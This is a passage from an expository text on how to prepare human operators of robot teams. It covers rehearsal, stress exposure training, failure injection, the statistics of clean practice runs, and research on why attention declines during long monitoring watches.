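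The researchers would record stress ratings during the mission, where operators looked, how quickly they noticed faults, and whether each takeover was worthwhile given the true value of *p*. If accurate confidence lowers stress by improving judgement, the group that saw representative runs should be calmer than the group that saw no robots, take over mainly at narrow doorways, and notice faults at least as quickly. If confidence lowers stress by reducing checking, the group that saw only successes should be at least as calm, but look less at all the robots and notice faults later.

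The researchers could test the role of checking more directly by having the simulator show every operator each robot's camera for a few seconds every minute. If the confident groups were calmer only when they could choose not to look, they were probably calmer because they checked less. The researchers could also make one robot much less reliable halfway through the mission without announcing it. Operators with good judgement should then trust that robot less, check it more often and perhaps feel more stressed for a while. If an operator still reported feeling calm while the robot kept getting stuck at doorways, the researchers could use the eye-movement record to see whether the operator had looked at it at all.

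## Preparation: rehearsal, testing and training under stress

Teams prepare operators before a mission so that familiar problems will not alarm them, but the word "preparation" covers at least four activities.

Learning the system means finding out what the controls do, what the robots can manage and how they usually fail. Rehearsing the mission means doing the whole job with the real time limit and the usual number of robots and reports. Testing the joint system means checking how well the operator and the machines work together, to find things to fix. Training for stress teaches people how pressure affects them and has them practise a task that has deliberately been made harder or more unpleasant.

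A single practice run can prepare an operator in four ways. The operator might learn that a legged robot slips on gravel, get used to reading reports while another robot waits for help, discover that the map freezes when two robots reconnect at once, and practice working under time pressure as a colleague counts down the minutes aloud. If the next run goes better, any of these could be the reason, so a team with only a few days left can't tell from the improvement alone which one to spend them on.

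Practice with the controls helps mainly by reducing the attention they require. Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, explain that stress narrows attention, so it does less harm to actions that need little attention. An operator who has to look for the waypoint button has less attention left for deciding where the robot should go.

A familiar fault is also less threatening, as the appraisal account predicts. Information may help even without practice. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment by Inzana and colleagues in which some people learned beforehand how stress would feel, what would happen during the task and what they could do about it. Under high stress, these people reported less anxiety and made fewer errors than those who had received only general instructions.

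Rehearsing the whole mission gives operators practice at combining tasks, which they don't get from practising each task separately. Driskell and Johnston cite research in which extensive practice on two separate tasks did not seem to help people do both at once. In other experiments, people who spent more than 50 hours practising reading while taking dictation ended up reading about as well as people who only read. An operator who is good at driving and at judging object reports may therefore still be bad at doing both together.

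Testing can help even if the operator learns nothing from it. If a test reveals that the map freezes and the team fixes it before the real operation, no operator has to cope with that fault during the operation.

### Rehearsal in robot competitions

NimbRo Rescue, a team from the University of Bonn, came fourth in the 2015 final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Several operators ran its robot, Momaro, with one driving, one controlling the arms and others in support. Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018) report in *NimbRo Rescue* that the team could test only small manipulation tasks until the hardware was finished. The team began regular runs of nearly the whole course about two weeks before the final, leaving out driving the car, getting out of it and climbing the stairs.

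Schwarz and colleagues call operator training an important part of preparing a teleoperated system, "if not the most important one". They think two weeks of training was enough only because each operator could practise on a separate interface and improve it independently. Relying on one operator for each interface meant that everyone had to stay healthy, so the team also trained backups for the central jobs.

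In the first run, Momaro completed seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes. In the second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion while the robot was getting out of the car, and the robot later became entangled in debris. The operators had never practised freeing it, and they lost so much time and power that several motors overheated.

The team also did well at tasks it had hardly practised, so missing rehearsals may not fully explain its problems. The driver had only a few trial runs, none with the engine on, but completed the driving task on the preparation day and both competition days. The team also succeeded at its first attempt at a surprise task, flipping a large switch, without a copy to practise on. The operator already knew how to position the robot's hand, which may have been the only skill the switch required, whereas getting out of a tangle probably also requires a plan.

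The same laboratory later had to train operators who had never seen its robot. The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, which held its final in November 2022, was a competition for robots that let a person move around, handle objects and talk to people in a distant place. In *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024) explain that the organisers wanted systems novices could use, so judges rather than developers operated the robots. The first guidelines called for untrained operators, but the organisers later decided that a complete beginner was unlikely to be proficient right away and allowed up to an hour of training.

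In the final of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, teams had 45 minutes to train the judge who would operate their robot (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023, *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition*). The Bonn team drew up a training schedule about eight weeks beforehand and tried it on outsiders in its laboratory, which exposed details it had overlooked. Trainers switched on the robot's head, arms, fingers and wheels one at a time, so that the judge could explore each before using the next. The judge then practised with copies of the competition objects. For the two hardest tasks, using a power drill and finding a rough stone by touch, trainers explained the methods their own experts used. Lenz and colleagues think judges might have understood the system better if they had experimented for themselves, but there wasn't time.

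The team also had software check the robot and the operator's station once a second, for example to see whether every device was connected and calibrated. Whenever an undetected error spoiled a test run, the team added a check for it. This is useful because nobody has to remember the problem under pressure.

Both judges who operated the robot in the final completed all ten tasks, in 8 minutes 15 seconds on the first day and 5 minutes 50 seconds on the second. The faster time doesn't show an effect of practice, because a different judge operated the robot on the second day, the team told that judge to take more risks, and the team had raised the robot's top speed.

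Lenz and colleagues later compared people with different amounts of training on three similar tasks:

| Group | People | Average time | Runs in which the experimenters had to put back a dropped bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory video only | 18 | 5 min 11 s | 7 |
| Video and 10 minutes of training | 14 | 2 min 22 s | 2 |
| Expert team members | 3 | 1 min 10 s | 0 |

Ten minutes of training seems to have made people about twice as fast. But the trained group practised on the test course, so they knew where the switch was and which tasks were coming. Some of their advantage might therefore disappear in a new room. The study also didn't put anyone under serious pressure.

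Before winning the Subterranean Challenge, Team CERBERUS responded to early operator errors by changing its interface and training two supervisors. It also held weekly test sessions and tested all its robots again the day before the prize run. That afternoon, the team considered software changes that might have fixed known problems, but decided not to install them because it could not test them thoroughly.

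The team's preparation still had one gap. With 18 minutes left in the prize run, the team launched a drone to explore a high cavity in the cave section, but it began exploring the upper part of the staging area instead. This happened because the software could not mark that space as off limits and the team had not used an old function for flying through the gate first. A safety pilot landed the drone, and it did not fly again.

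These accounts make it plausible that rehearsal helped, but they can't show how much. No team entered the same competition twice with the same robots, once with rehearsals and once without. A team that finishes its hardware early has more time to rehearse and probably has better hardware too. Rehearsals also improve the software, so a good result may come more from software fixes than from the operator's practice. Successful teams are also more likely to write about their methods, so there may be no record of teams that rehearsed just as well and lost.

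### Stress inoculation and stress exposure training

Controlled experiments offer better evidence about training for stress, though most did not involve robots. The psychologist Donald Meichenbaum and colleagues developed stress inoculation training in the early 1970s as a treatment for phobias. Like a vaccine, it is meant to give people a manageable dose of stress before they face the real situation.

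Driskell and Johnston adapted the method for demanding jobs and called it stress exposure training. Their version aims to keep people performing well, whereas the original therapy aims mainly to relieve distress and relies on a skilled therapist, often working with one client. Stress exposure training has three phases.

In the first phase, trainers explain what stress feels like, what is likely to cause it and how it affects the work. They might tell a robot operator that a pounding heart is normal, that several robots may stop communicating near the end of a run, and that the usual mistake is to concentrate on one robot and forget the rest. In the second, trainees learn skills for dealing with stress, such as returning their attention to the task after a distraction or deciding which task comes first. In the third, they practise the job while the trainer gradually adds pressure.

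The third phase is necessary because people who learn a skill in calm conditions may not be able to use it under pressure. Driskell and Johnston cite an experiment by Zakay and Wooler in which ordinary training improved people's decisions under normal conditions but not when time was short. However, intense stress at the start of training can interfere with learning the basic skill. Stress training also seems to work only if trainees experience some success. If a trainer makes four robots fail in an operator's first week, the operator may mainly learn that the job is impossible.

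Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. They examined the training's effect on performance anxiety (anxiety about a particular activity, such as an exam or a speech), state anxiety (how anxious people feel at the moment) and performance. The last column below converts their correlations into differences between trained and untrained people, assuming the two groups were the same size.

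| Outcome | Number of comparisons | Correlation with training | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less performance anxiety | 19 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Less state anxiety | 40 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Better performance | 11 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.6 standard deviations would put the average trained person ahead of about 73% of untrained people. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it comes from 11 comparisons, only one of which took place outside a laboratory. Nine compared trained people with a group that received no contact. For both kinds of anxiety, the benefit was smaller when the comparison group spent the same time on another activity, so some of the relief came simply from taking part in something.

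More training sessions were associated with larger reductions in anxiety, but not with larger gains in performance. Practising coping skills in the imagination reduced performance anxiety more than acting them out did (correlations of 0.61 and 0.27), but improved performance less (0.16 and 0.48). The studies being compared also differed in other ways, and some comparisons involve very few studies. Still, these results are a good reason not to judge a training course by how confident people feel at the end.

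The studies also date from 1977 to 1991, and many dealt with problems such as exam nerves. Saunders and colleagues wanted to examine graduated practice, in which people use their skills under steadily increasing stress, but too few studies included it. The meta-analysis therefore supports the general method but does not test graduated practice, the part most like a hard rehearsal.

Later studies in sport and law enforcement help to fill that gap. Across 14 of them, with 394 participants, practising under pressure improved performance under pressure by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, a medium effect, after one outlier was removed. These studies do not establish how long the benefit lasts or whether it holds in real competitions or police work. The US Army has continued to use stress exposure training, and *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training*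 (Johnston and Patton, 2022) studied squads on a three-day course.

### From a bucket of ice water to an aircraft

An experiment with novice pilots comes closer to operating a machine. In *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) randomly divided 30 people with no flying experience into two groups. Everyone first learned to hold a heading and make turns in a flight simulator. The stress-trained group then put one foot in ice water for five minutes while hearing advice to breathe normally, concentrate on the task and pay close attention to the flight limits. They practised flying for ten more minutes with the foot still in the water. The control group rehearsed the task mentally for five minutes, then practised flying for ten minutes without the ice water.

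Soon afterwards, each participant flew a real light aircraft for 15 minutes with an instructor beside them. Participants could see only one display. The stress-trained group flew more smoothly according to the aircraft's sensors, and instructors who did not know which training each person had received rated that group higher. On each measure, the training accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people.

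But the stress-trained group felt no less stressed in the air than the control group. In an earlier experiment by McClernon, which used the ice water in both the training and the test, stress training had also lowered reported stress. McClernon and colleagues suggest that people in the earlier experiment got used to the cold, while those in the aircraft had learned to keep their attention on the task while stressed. That would be a useful skill for an operator whose robots are failing, because some failures will be stressful even after training.

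The experiment doesn't show that the ice water was necessary. Only the stress-trained group heard the advice, and some of it was about flying accurately rather than coping with stress, so the advice alone might have produced the whole difference. The flight also came shortly after the training, so the benefit could have faded by the following week.

A robot team can't predict what will go wrong, so stress training would be of little use to it if the training worked only for the exact stress practised. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested this in two experiments. Participants did a laboratory task under stress before training, after training, and again under changed conditions. In the first experiment, participants who had trained with noise switched to time pressure, and vice versa. In the second, participants kept the same stress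 but switched to a task they had not trained for.

The training lowered reported stress and improved performance, and these benefits lasted after both kinds of switch. This result and the flight experiment are encouraging, but noise and a tight deadline are fairly mild stressors. People in the first experiment were also doing the task for the third time, so ordinary practice could have helped keep their scores up. Coping skills may also transfer when technical skills do not, so a person who has learned to ignore a loud noise may still need to learn how to get a robot out of a ditch.

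### Overlearning and skill decay

Overlearning means continuing to practise a task after one can do it correctly. Driskell and Johnston give the example of soldiers who took apart and reassembled a machine gun. Those who had practised beyond basic proficiency made 65% fewer errors than the others when tested eight weeks later.

In 1992 Driskell, Willis and Copper published a meta-analysis of such studies. Driskell and Mullen (1995) report in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments* that, in this analysis, overlearning improved retention for both physical and mental tasks, but the improvement disappeared after about five to six weeks. They therefore recommend further training every three to four weeks. The benefit faded more slowly for physical tasks, which may explain why the soldiers still had an advantage at eight weeks.

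People who overlearn a procedure still remember some of it after six weeks, but by then they have lost their advantage over people who stopped practising sooner. The benefit of extra practice may fade relatively quickly for supervisors, because much of their work is mental, such as working out why a robot has gone silent. Shorter sessions closer to a competition would therefore prepare them better than an intensive training camp two months before it.

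Overlearning can also make people rigid, so that they may keep giving the same response when it is no longer right. An operator who has practised backing a vehicle off a rail until it takes no thought saves attention, but may also back up when another robot is parked directly behind the vehicle. Repetition is safest for actions that stay the same in every mission, such as switching between cameras or stopping a robot. Operators probably need varied practice more than repetition for decisions that depend on the situation.

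The decision methods taught in training also have to suit the time available. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which people learned either to compare all their options systematically or to consider only a few and decide quickly. The second group did better on a realistic task with time pressure and unclear information. An operator who has always practiced by discussing each choice without time pressure may have learned a method that is too slow for a real run.

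### What 20 clean rehearsals prove

If each full rehearsal has an independent probability *p* of failure, the probability that a team completes 20 without a failure is (1 − *p*)²⁰. A team whose system fails in one mission out of ten would therefore still have about a 12% chance of a perfect record over 20 rehearsals.

The highest failure rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the record solves (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%. If the true rate were any higher, 20 clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. In this sense, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 14%.

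| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure in the 20 runs would raise the limit to about 22%. The true rate may well be much lower than these limits, and a team that knows its equipment may have other reasons to think so, but the clean runs alone cannot prove it.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If the team installs new software after the twelfth run, only the last eight runs tested the version it will use, and the limit goes back up to 31%. A small, well-understood change probably doesn't invalidate all the earlier runs, but someone has to judge that because the formula doesn't account for it. This is a good argument for CERBERUS's decision to leave its software alone on the last day, since a known fault that the supervisor can work around may be safer than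 an untested repair.

More importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the rehearsals. Suppose the radio worked well in 18 of the 20 runs and badly in two. The team then has only two clean runs with a bad radio link, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% on such missions. If the team never rehearsed with a bad link, it has no direct evidence of how often those missions would fail.

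At the XPRIZE final, teams had to connect their robots to the organisers' wireless network, and some struggled to get started. One team needed more than 16 of its 25 minutes to get its robot moving. Even perfect results on the laboratory's own network would not have ruled out such delays at a new site.

### Familiar courses, tired crews and injected failures

A clean record on a familiar course can make an operator overconfident. After 20 runs in the same building, the operator knows which doorway is narrow and where the radio link fails, and may mistake this knowledge for skill at exploring unknown places. Watching autonomous runs can also build unjustified trust in the machine if they all go well. Changing the course between rehearsals partly solves this but makes scores harder to compare, so a team may want to keep one standard course for measuring progress and practice on others.

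Rehearsals also take time and energy. NimbRo Rescue worked out how to climb the stairs only on the night before its second run. Anyone who stays up late for one more test may gain a little skill but start the next run tired.

After many clean runs, a tired crew has a reason to stop, because each further run lowers the upper limit on the failure rate only slightly. The first five clean runs lower it to 45%, but going from 20 to 25 lowers it only from 14% to 11%. If each run takes an hour, plus half an hour to set up, those last five runs take a working day. One more run may still be worthwhile if it tests something new, such as the actual radio network. Another run under the same conditions is usually not worthwhile unless the operator still needs the practice.

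Clean rehearsals also give the operator no practice at dealing with failure, however many the team runs. This is a small-scale version of Bainbridge's last irony. Suppose a fault that needs manual recovery occurs in 2% of runs. The chance of not seeing it in 20 rehearsals is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A team running one rehearsal a week would see the fault about once a year, whereas Driskell and Mullen's rule for overlearned skills suggests practising every three to four weeks.

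Teams can prepare for failures by causing them on purpose, a practice known as failure injection. A colleague could stop a robot by remote control, cut its radio link or freeze its camera picture. The same exercise lets the operator practise the recovery, tests the team's alarms and, if the fault comes at an awkward time, adds stress. NimbRo Rescue, for example, could have deliberately tangled its robot Momaro in debris a week before the final and let the operators find a way out.

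How the team introduces a fault in training determines what the operator learns. If a colleague announces that the camera is about to freeze, the operator practises the recovery but not noticing the problem. If the fault always comes ten minutes into the run, the operator learns to expect it then. Unannounced faults at varying times are better practice for noticing, but a beginner should probably learn the recovery calmly first and succeed at it a few times.

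Frequent injected faults can also distort an operator's trust. A robot that fails in every second rehearsal but only one real mission in 50 will seem much less reliable than it is, and the operator may start taking over unnecessarily. The trainer can reduce this by explaining afterwards which faults were artificial and how often real ones occur. The team also has to leave the runs with injected faults out of its estimate of the system's failure rate, but can use them to estimate separately how often the operator recovers.

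Some failures, such as rolling a team's only tracked vehicle down a slope, are too dangerous or expensive to cause with real equipment. A simulator can show the same warning signs and accept the same commands, although the operator knows that nothing will break. Operators can also use mental practice, in which they imagine carrying out a procedure step by step. Driskell and Johnston report that it improves performance, though somewhat less than physical practice does, and consider it particularly suitable for tasks that are dangerous or rare. But it gives no feedback, so an operator who imagines the wrong way to free a robot will become more fluent in it.

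For someone who reviews a coding agent's work, an injected failure would be a planted defect like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. An employer who tried this would need to record where each defect was and remove any the reviewer missed before the code went into use.

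## Why attention declines over a long watch

An operator who has practised every recovery still has to notice that something has gone wrong. Wartime radar observers often failed to notice submarines, and in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on the job of finding out why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). The Royal Air Force also wanted to know how long a radar operator's shift should be.

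### The Clock Test

Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display that he could control exactly. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face like the hand of a clock, one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report this. It made 12 double jumps in each half-hour, 45 seconds to ten minutes apart, among about 1,800 movements. The main watch lasted two hours.

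The task was easy for a few minutes and then became harder. According to the National Academies, detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and more gradually over the remaining hour and a half. These figures are half-hour averages, so they can't show when the decline began. Later experiments that measured detection over shorter intervals suggest that at least half of the eventual decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and nearly all of it within 20 to 35 minutes.

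Mackworth also varied the conditions, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A half-hour break restored performance completely. One group also had to listen for a telephone, which rang only once, after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call worsened their performance overall, but they improved sharply once it came. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

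These results are hard to explain with any simple theory. The telephone call helped, which it should not have done if observers had run out of some mental resource. Loss of motivation doesn't fit either, because the danger zone should then have helped too. The call was both an interruption and an appeal to try harder, so it isn't clear which of the two worked.

### What counts as a vigilance decrement

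The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection, or slowing of response, as a monitoring task goes on. Researchers measure it by comparing the same people on the same task earlier and later in the watch. An observer whose detection rate falls from 95% to 80% shows a decrement, while one who catches 60% of signals in every quarter of the watch does not, even though the first observer does better throughout.

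A manager who checks only for a decline in detection can miss a serious problem, because detection may be poor from the start. The National Academies describe experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between six and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 early studies and found that detection later in a watch depended mainly on how many signals people detected at the start. Few researchers had properly measured how well people could see the signal when fresh. For stationary signals, such as a light that gets brighter, the decline in detection was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes as well as failing attention. He called the decline "more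 presumed than established". Researchers have since replicated it hundreds of times, but mostly as a group average. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow their group's smooth curve, so the curve is a poor guide to when a particular operator will start missing signals.

Sleepiness is a separate problem, though it makes the decrement worse. A person who has slept badly may be slow from the first minute, while a rested person can start well and decline within minutes. Sleep researchers use the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, in which people stop a timer as soon as it appears, and a response of half a second or longer usually counts as a lapse. Even a three-minute version can detect lost sleep, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement*, but it is too short to show how someone will perform after an hour. An employer would need to test people at the start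 of a shift to detect sleepiness and take repeated measurements during it to detect a decrement.

### Sensitivity and caution

An observer may report fewer signals because signals have become harder to tell from everything else. Or the observer may see them just as clearly but be less willing to report the doubtful ones. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits.

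The theory assumes that every movement of the pointer makes an impression on the observer, and that the strength of the impression varies. Some single jumps look rather long and some double jumps look rather short. The observer sets a cutoff and reports anything above it. If the impressions from signals and non-signals both follow bell curves of the same width, two formulas describe the observer:

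d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that the observer reports as signals. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher value means a more cautious observer.

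Suppose an observer starts by catching 85% of signals and later catches 70%:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.036 | −1.645 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, fewer false alarms | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.524 | −2.054 | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, as many false alarms | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.524 | −1.645 | 2.17 | 0.56 |

If false alarms fall to 2%, the observer has mostly become more cautious, since d′ has hardly changed. If they stay at 5%, the observer has lost sensitivity. The criterion also rises in this second case, even though the observer's cutoff hasn't moved relative to the single jumps, because the criterion is measured from the midpoint between single and double jumps. The double jumps have become less distinct, which moves that midpoint closer to the single jumps and farther below the cutoff.

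Becoming more cautious can be sensible. On Mackworth's clock, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 90 false alarms every half-hour, against 12 real signals. An observer with a d′ of 2.68 who wanted to make as few errors as possible would raise c to about 1.87. That would leave about one false alarm per half-hour, but the observer would catch only 30% of the double jumps. This is a good strategy if all errors are equally serious, but a very bad one if each missed signal is an enemy submarine.

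People may grow more cautious about reporting signals because they start out expecting too many, often after a practice session full of them. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's analysis of 30 studies, in which observers at first reported more signals than there were, then reduced their reports towards the real number. On this view, much of the decline is a correction of early over-reporting. This would explain growing caution without fatigue, but not a loss of sensitivity.

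### Has sensitivity really fallen?

The first experiments to apply the theory gave conflicting results. In 1963 the British psychologists Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers grew more cautious but stayed just as sensitive. That same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell in people watching for brief pauses in the steady movement of a clock hand.

To reconcile such results, Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, people listened for 45 minutes either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than usual. Only the second task required them to remember a standard. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, but sensitivity fell only in the memory task at the faster rate, 30 sounds a minute.

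Later evidence contradicted this rule. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found an average drop in sensitivity of 0.71 on their standardized scale. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity also dropped in slow tasks that needed no memory, although there were few of them.

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these drops in sensitivity were measurement errors. Suppose an observer becomes more cautious during the watch, so that the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.016% and the hit rate falls from 85% to 70%. Sensitivity (d′) has not changed. But with 200 non-signals in each period, the observer will probably make no false alarms in either. A researcher who uses the common fix of counting zero as half a false alarm will calculate a d′ of 3.84 for the first period and 3.33 for the second, and wrongly conclude that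 sensitivity has fallen.

Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, such as names of animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every word. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, observers had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Fraulini (2017) objected in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings* that the experiment was not a suitable test of sensitivity in vigilance tasks. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier evidence, some of which came from tasks with plenty of false alarms. The argument about zeros is sound, but it can't explain away those results.

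### Lapses of attention

Both formulas assume that the observer is attending to every event. During a lapse, the observer may be looking straight at the display while thinking about dinner, and does not report even an obvious signal.

Lapses can look like lower sensitivity combined with greater caution. If the observer in the table kept the same sensitivity and cutoff but noticed nothing during 18% of the watch, hits would fall from 85% to 70% and false alarms from 5% to about 4%. The formulas would then give a lower d′ (2.26) and a higher c (0.61).

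To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need to present signals of many strengths and plot how often people report a signal at each strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain how to read this curve in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Greater caution shifts it towards stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top because people sometimes miss even the strongest signals. Guesses raise the bottom because people sometimes report a signal when there is almost none.

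McCarley and Yamani introduced this method to vigilance research in 2021. They compared the first and last parts of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found greater caution, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last part. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) applied the method to 553 people who had done another task. But in that study, greater caution and more lapses explained the decline.

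McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then ran a larger experiment under conditions that should have made a loss of sensitivity likely. In it, 356 people judged the gap between two small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute. People grew more cautious, lapsed more often and became less likely to guess yes, but a comparison of models gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and concluded that its apparent loss came from fitting the wrong model. This is the best evidence so far that sensitivity often does not decline, though it concerns only one kind of visual judgement.

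The loss can also be very small. Gyles and colleagues showed people four three-digit readings at a time and asked whether the readings came from a normal source or one with a different average. This task is more like reading instruments than watching for a flash. By the last four minutes, people lapsed more often, but their estimates of the average had become more precise. These effects partly cancelled out, and detection changed little.

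### Tasks that make the decline worse

The rate of events matters a great deal, even when nearly all of them are harmless. The National Academies report that attention tends to decline more steeply when people have to inspect more events per minute, and not just because signals make up a smaller share of them. Irregular timing also hurts performance, because people can rest between events that come exactly every 12 seconds but not when the next one might come at any moment.

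Faint or brief signals are harder to keep detecting, although making a signal last longer than about four seconds helps little. People also do worse when they don't know where a signal will appear, and they tend to watch the places where signals have been most common. An operator watching six camera feeds might therefore keep looking at the robot that usually gets stuck and miss another robot's first failure.

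The evidence is mixed on how a task's complexity affects the decline. Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and their performance fell from the first signal onward. Adams's observers watched many more sources, but their performance declined little. Practice may explain part of the difference between tasks. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a detection task until it became automatic showed no decline, while those who still had to think about each decision did.

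### Falling arousal

Many early researchers thought that a quiet watch made people drowsy. In their view, the brain needs varied stimulation to stay alert, but a watch repeats the same few sights, so arousal falls and the observer becomes slower and less likely to respond.

Stimulants provide some of the best evidence on why attention declines. Nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine each reversed a vigilance decrement in rats, according to Klein and Feltmate, and caffeine reduced a similar decline in jumping spiders. But a drug can improve performance without correcting the cause of the decline.

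The arousal theory has more trouble explaining why attention declines more steeply when events come faster, since the added stimulation should keep people alert. The psychologist Michael Posner suggested that general alertness falls in slow tasks, while in fast ones the brain responds less and less to signals that resemble the events it keeps seeing. If he is right, the arousal theory would explain the decline on slow watches, such as a quiet night shift, but not on fast ones.

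### Depleted resources

The resource theory starts from the opposite assumption, that watching is hard work. Telling signals from non-signals uses a limited mental capacity. A continuous watch gives people no time to replenish it, so less and less is left for each decision. More demanding tasks should use it up faster.

Several experiments fit this prediction, including some in which people had to remember locations while they watched, but a recent one did not. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) showed 30 adults pairs of lines. In one version people compared the two lines with each other, and in the other they compared both with a remembered length. Accuracy fell from 91% in the first quarter to 89% afterwards, with no significant difference between the versions. People made more false alarms when they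 did not have to use memory, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The results of McCarley and colleagues are an even bigger problem for the theory, because a shortage of capacity should make signals harder to distinguish. Occasional shortages could produce lapses, but the theory's defenders would then need to explain why people judge the next signal as well as ever when their capacity has supposedly run out.

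As with active fatigue, it is unclear what gets used up. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one proposal in which active brain cells run low on glucose and can draw on glycogen, a stored form of it, when the task seems worth the effort. This could explain why people sometimes recover briefly when offered a reward. Researchers have not yet shown that changes in these stores cause the decline in attention.

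### Mindlessness and mind-wandering

In another group of theories, monotony causes the decline in attention. Because almost every event calls for the same response, people start responding without thinking. This frees their attention, which drifts to memories, worries or plans. They then miss the rare event that needs a different response.

In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 310 students to see whether the two changes go together. The students did a ten-minute online task in which digits appeared one at a time, and they had to press a key for every digit except 3. The program asked them fifteen times to rate their attention from 1 (completely on the task) to 5 (completely off it).

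Between the first and last thirds of the task, average mind-wandering rose from about 1.44 to 1.82, and a measure of accuracy fell by 7%. Students whose mind-wandering increased more tended to lose more accuracy (the two changes had a correlation of −0.48), and their response times also became more variable.

The correlation can't show that wandering thoughts caused the errors. Fatigue might have made students both daydream more and make more mistakes, and noticing a mistake could also have set off distracting thoughts. The task was also nearly the opposite of a watch in which the observer hardly ever responds. Students pressed a key almost every two seconds, and their errors were failures to stop a habitual movement rather than failures to notice a blip.

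Monotony also can't easily explain why performance declines more steeply on some harder tasks. Boredom and overload may both contribute. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though other studies have not always replicated this result.

### Failing control of attention

In 2015 Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined parts of the resource and mind-wandering theories. They assumed that people's total capacity stays the same throughout the watch, and that their minds drift to unrelated thoughts unless they exert control to stay on the task. As the watch continues, people exert less control, so more of their capacity goes to other thoughts.

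This account explains how a telephone call can restore performance at once, since the capacity was still there. It also fits the increase in lapses, and it has some direct support. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, people whose control of attention declined more during a task also showed a larger vigilance decrement, though the relationship was weak. But another study found no decline in control over time.

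The theory's main gap is why control declines if nothing runs out. Its supporters suggest that people settle into an easier strategy because signals are so rare. Curley and colleagues give a more specific version, based on Robert Hockey's account of effort. In their version, staying on the task is unpleasant, so people take brief rests called microlapses, and their wish to keep resting grows with time. When their performance drops too far below their goal, they try harder again. This would produce irregular lapses and recoveries instead of a smooth decline.

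### Opportunity cost

In economics, an opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up by making a choice. Someone who attends to a blank screen gives up a conversation or an interesting thought. According to the opportunity-cost theory, people keep comparing watching with such alternatives, mostly without being aware of it. Watching brings little reward when nothing happens, so the alternatives gradually look better and attention moves to them.

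The theory predicts that people will do better if the task is worth more to them. In Schwartzman and colleagues' study, students who said they were more motivated or interested had smaller increases in mind-wandering and in the variability of their response times, but their accuracy did not fall significantly less. They rated their motivation and interest after finishing, so some may have felt motivated because they had done well.

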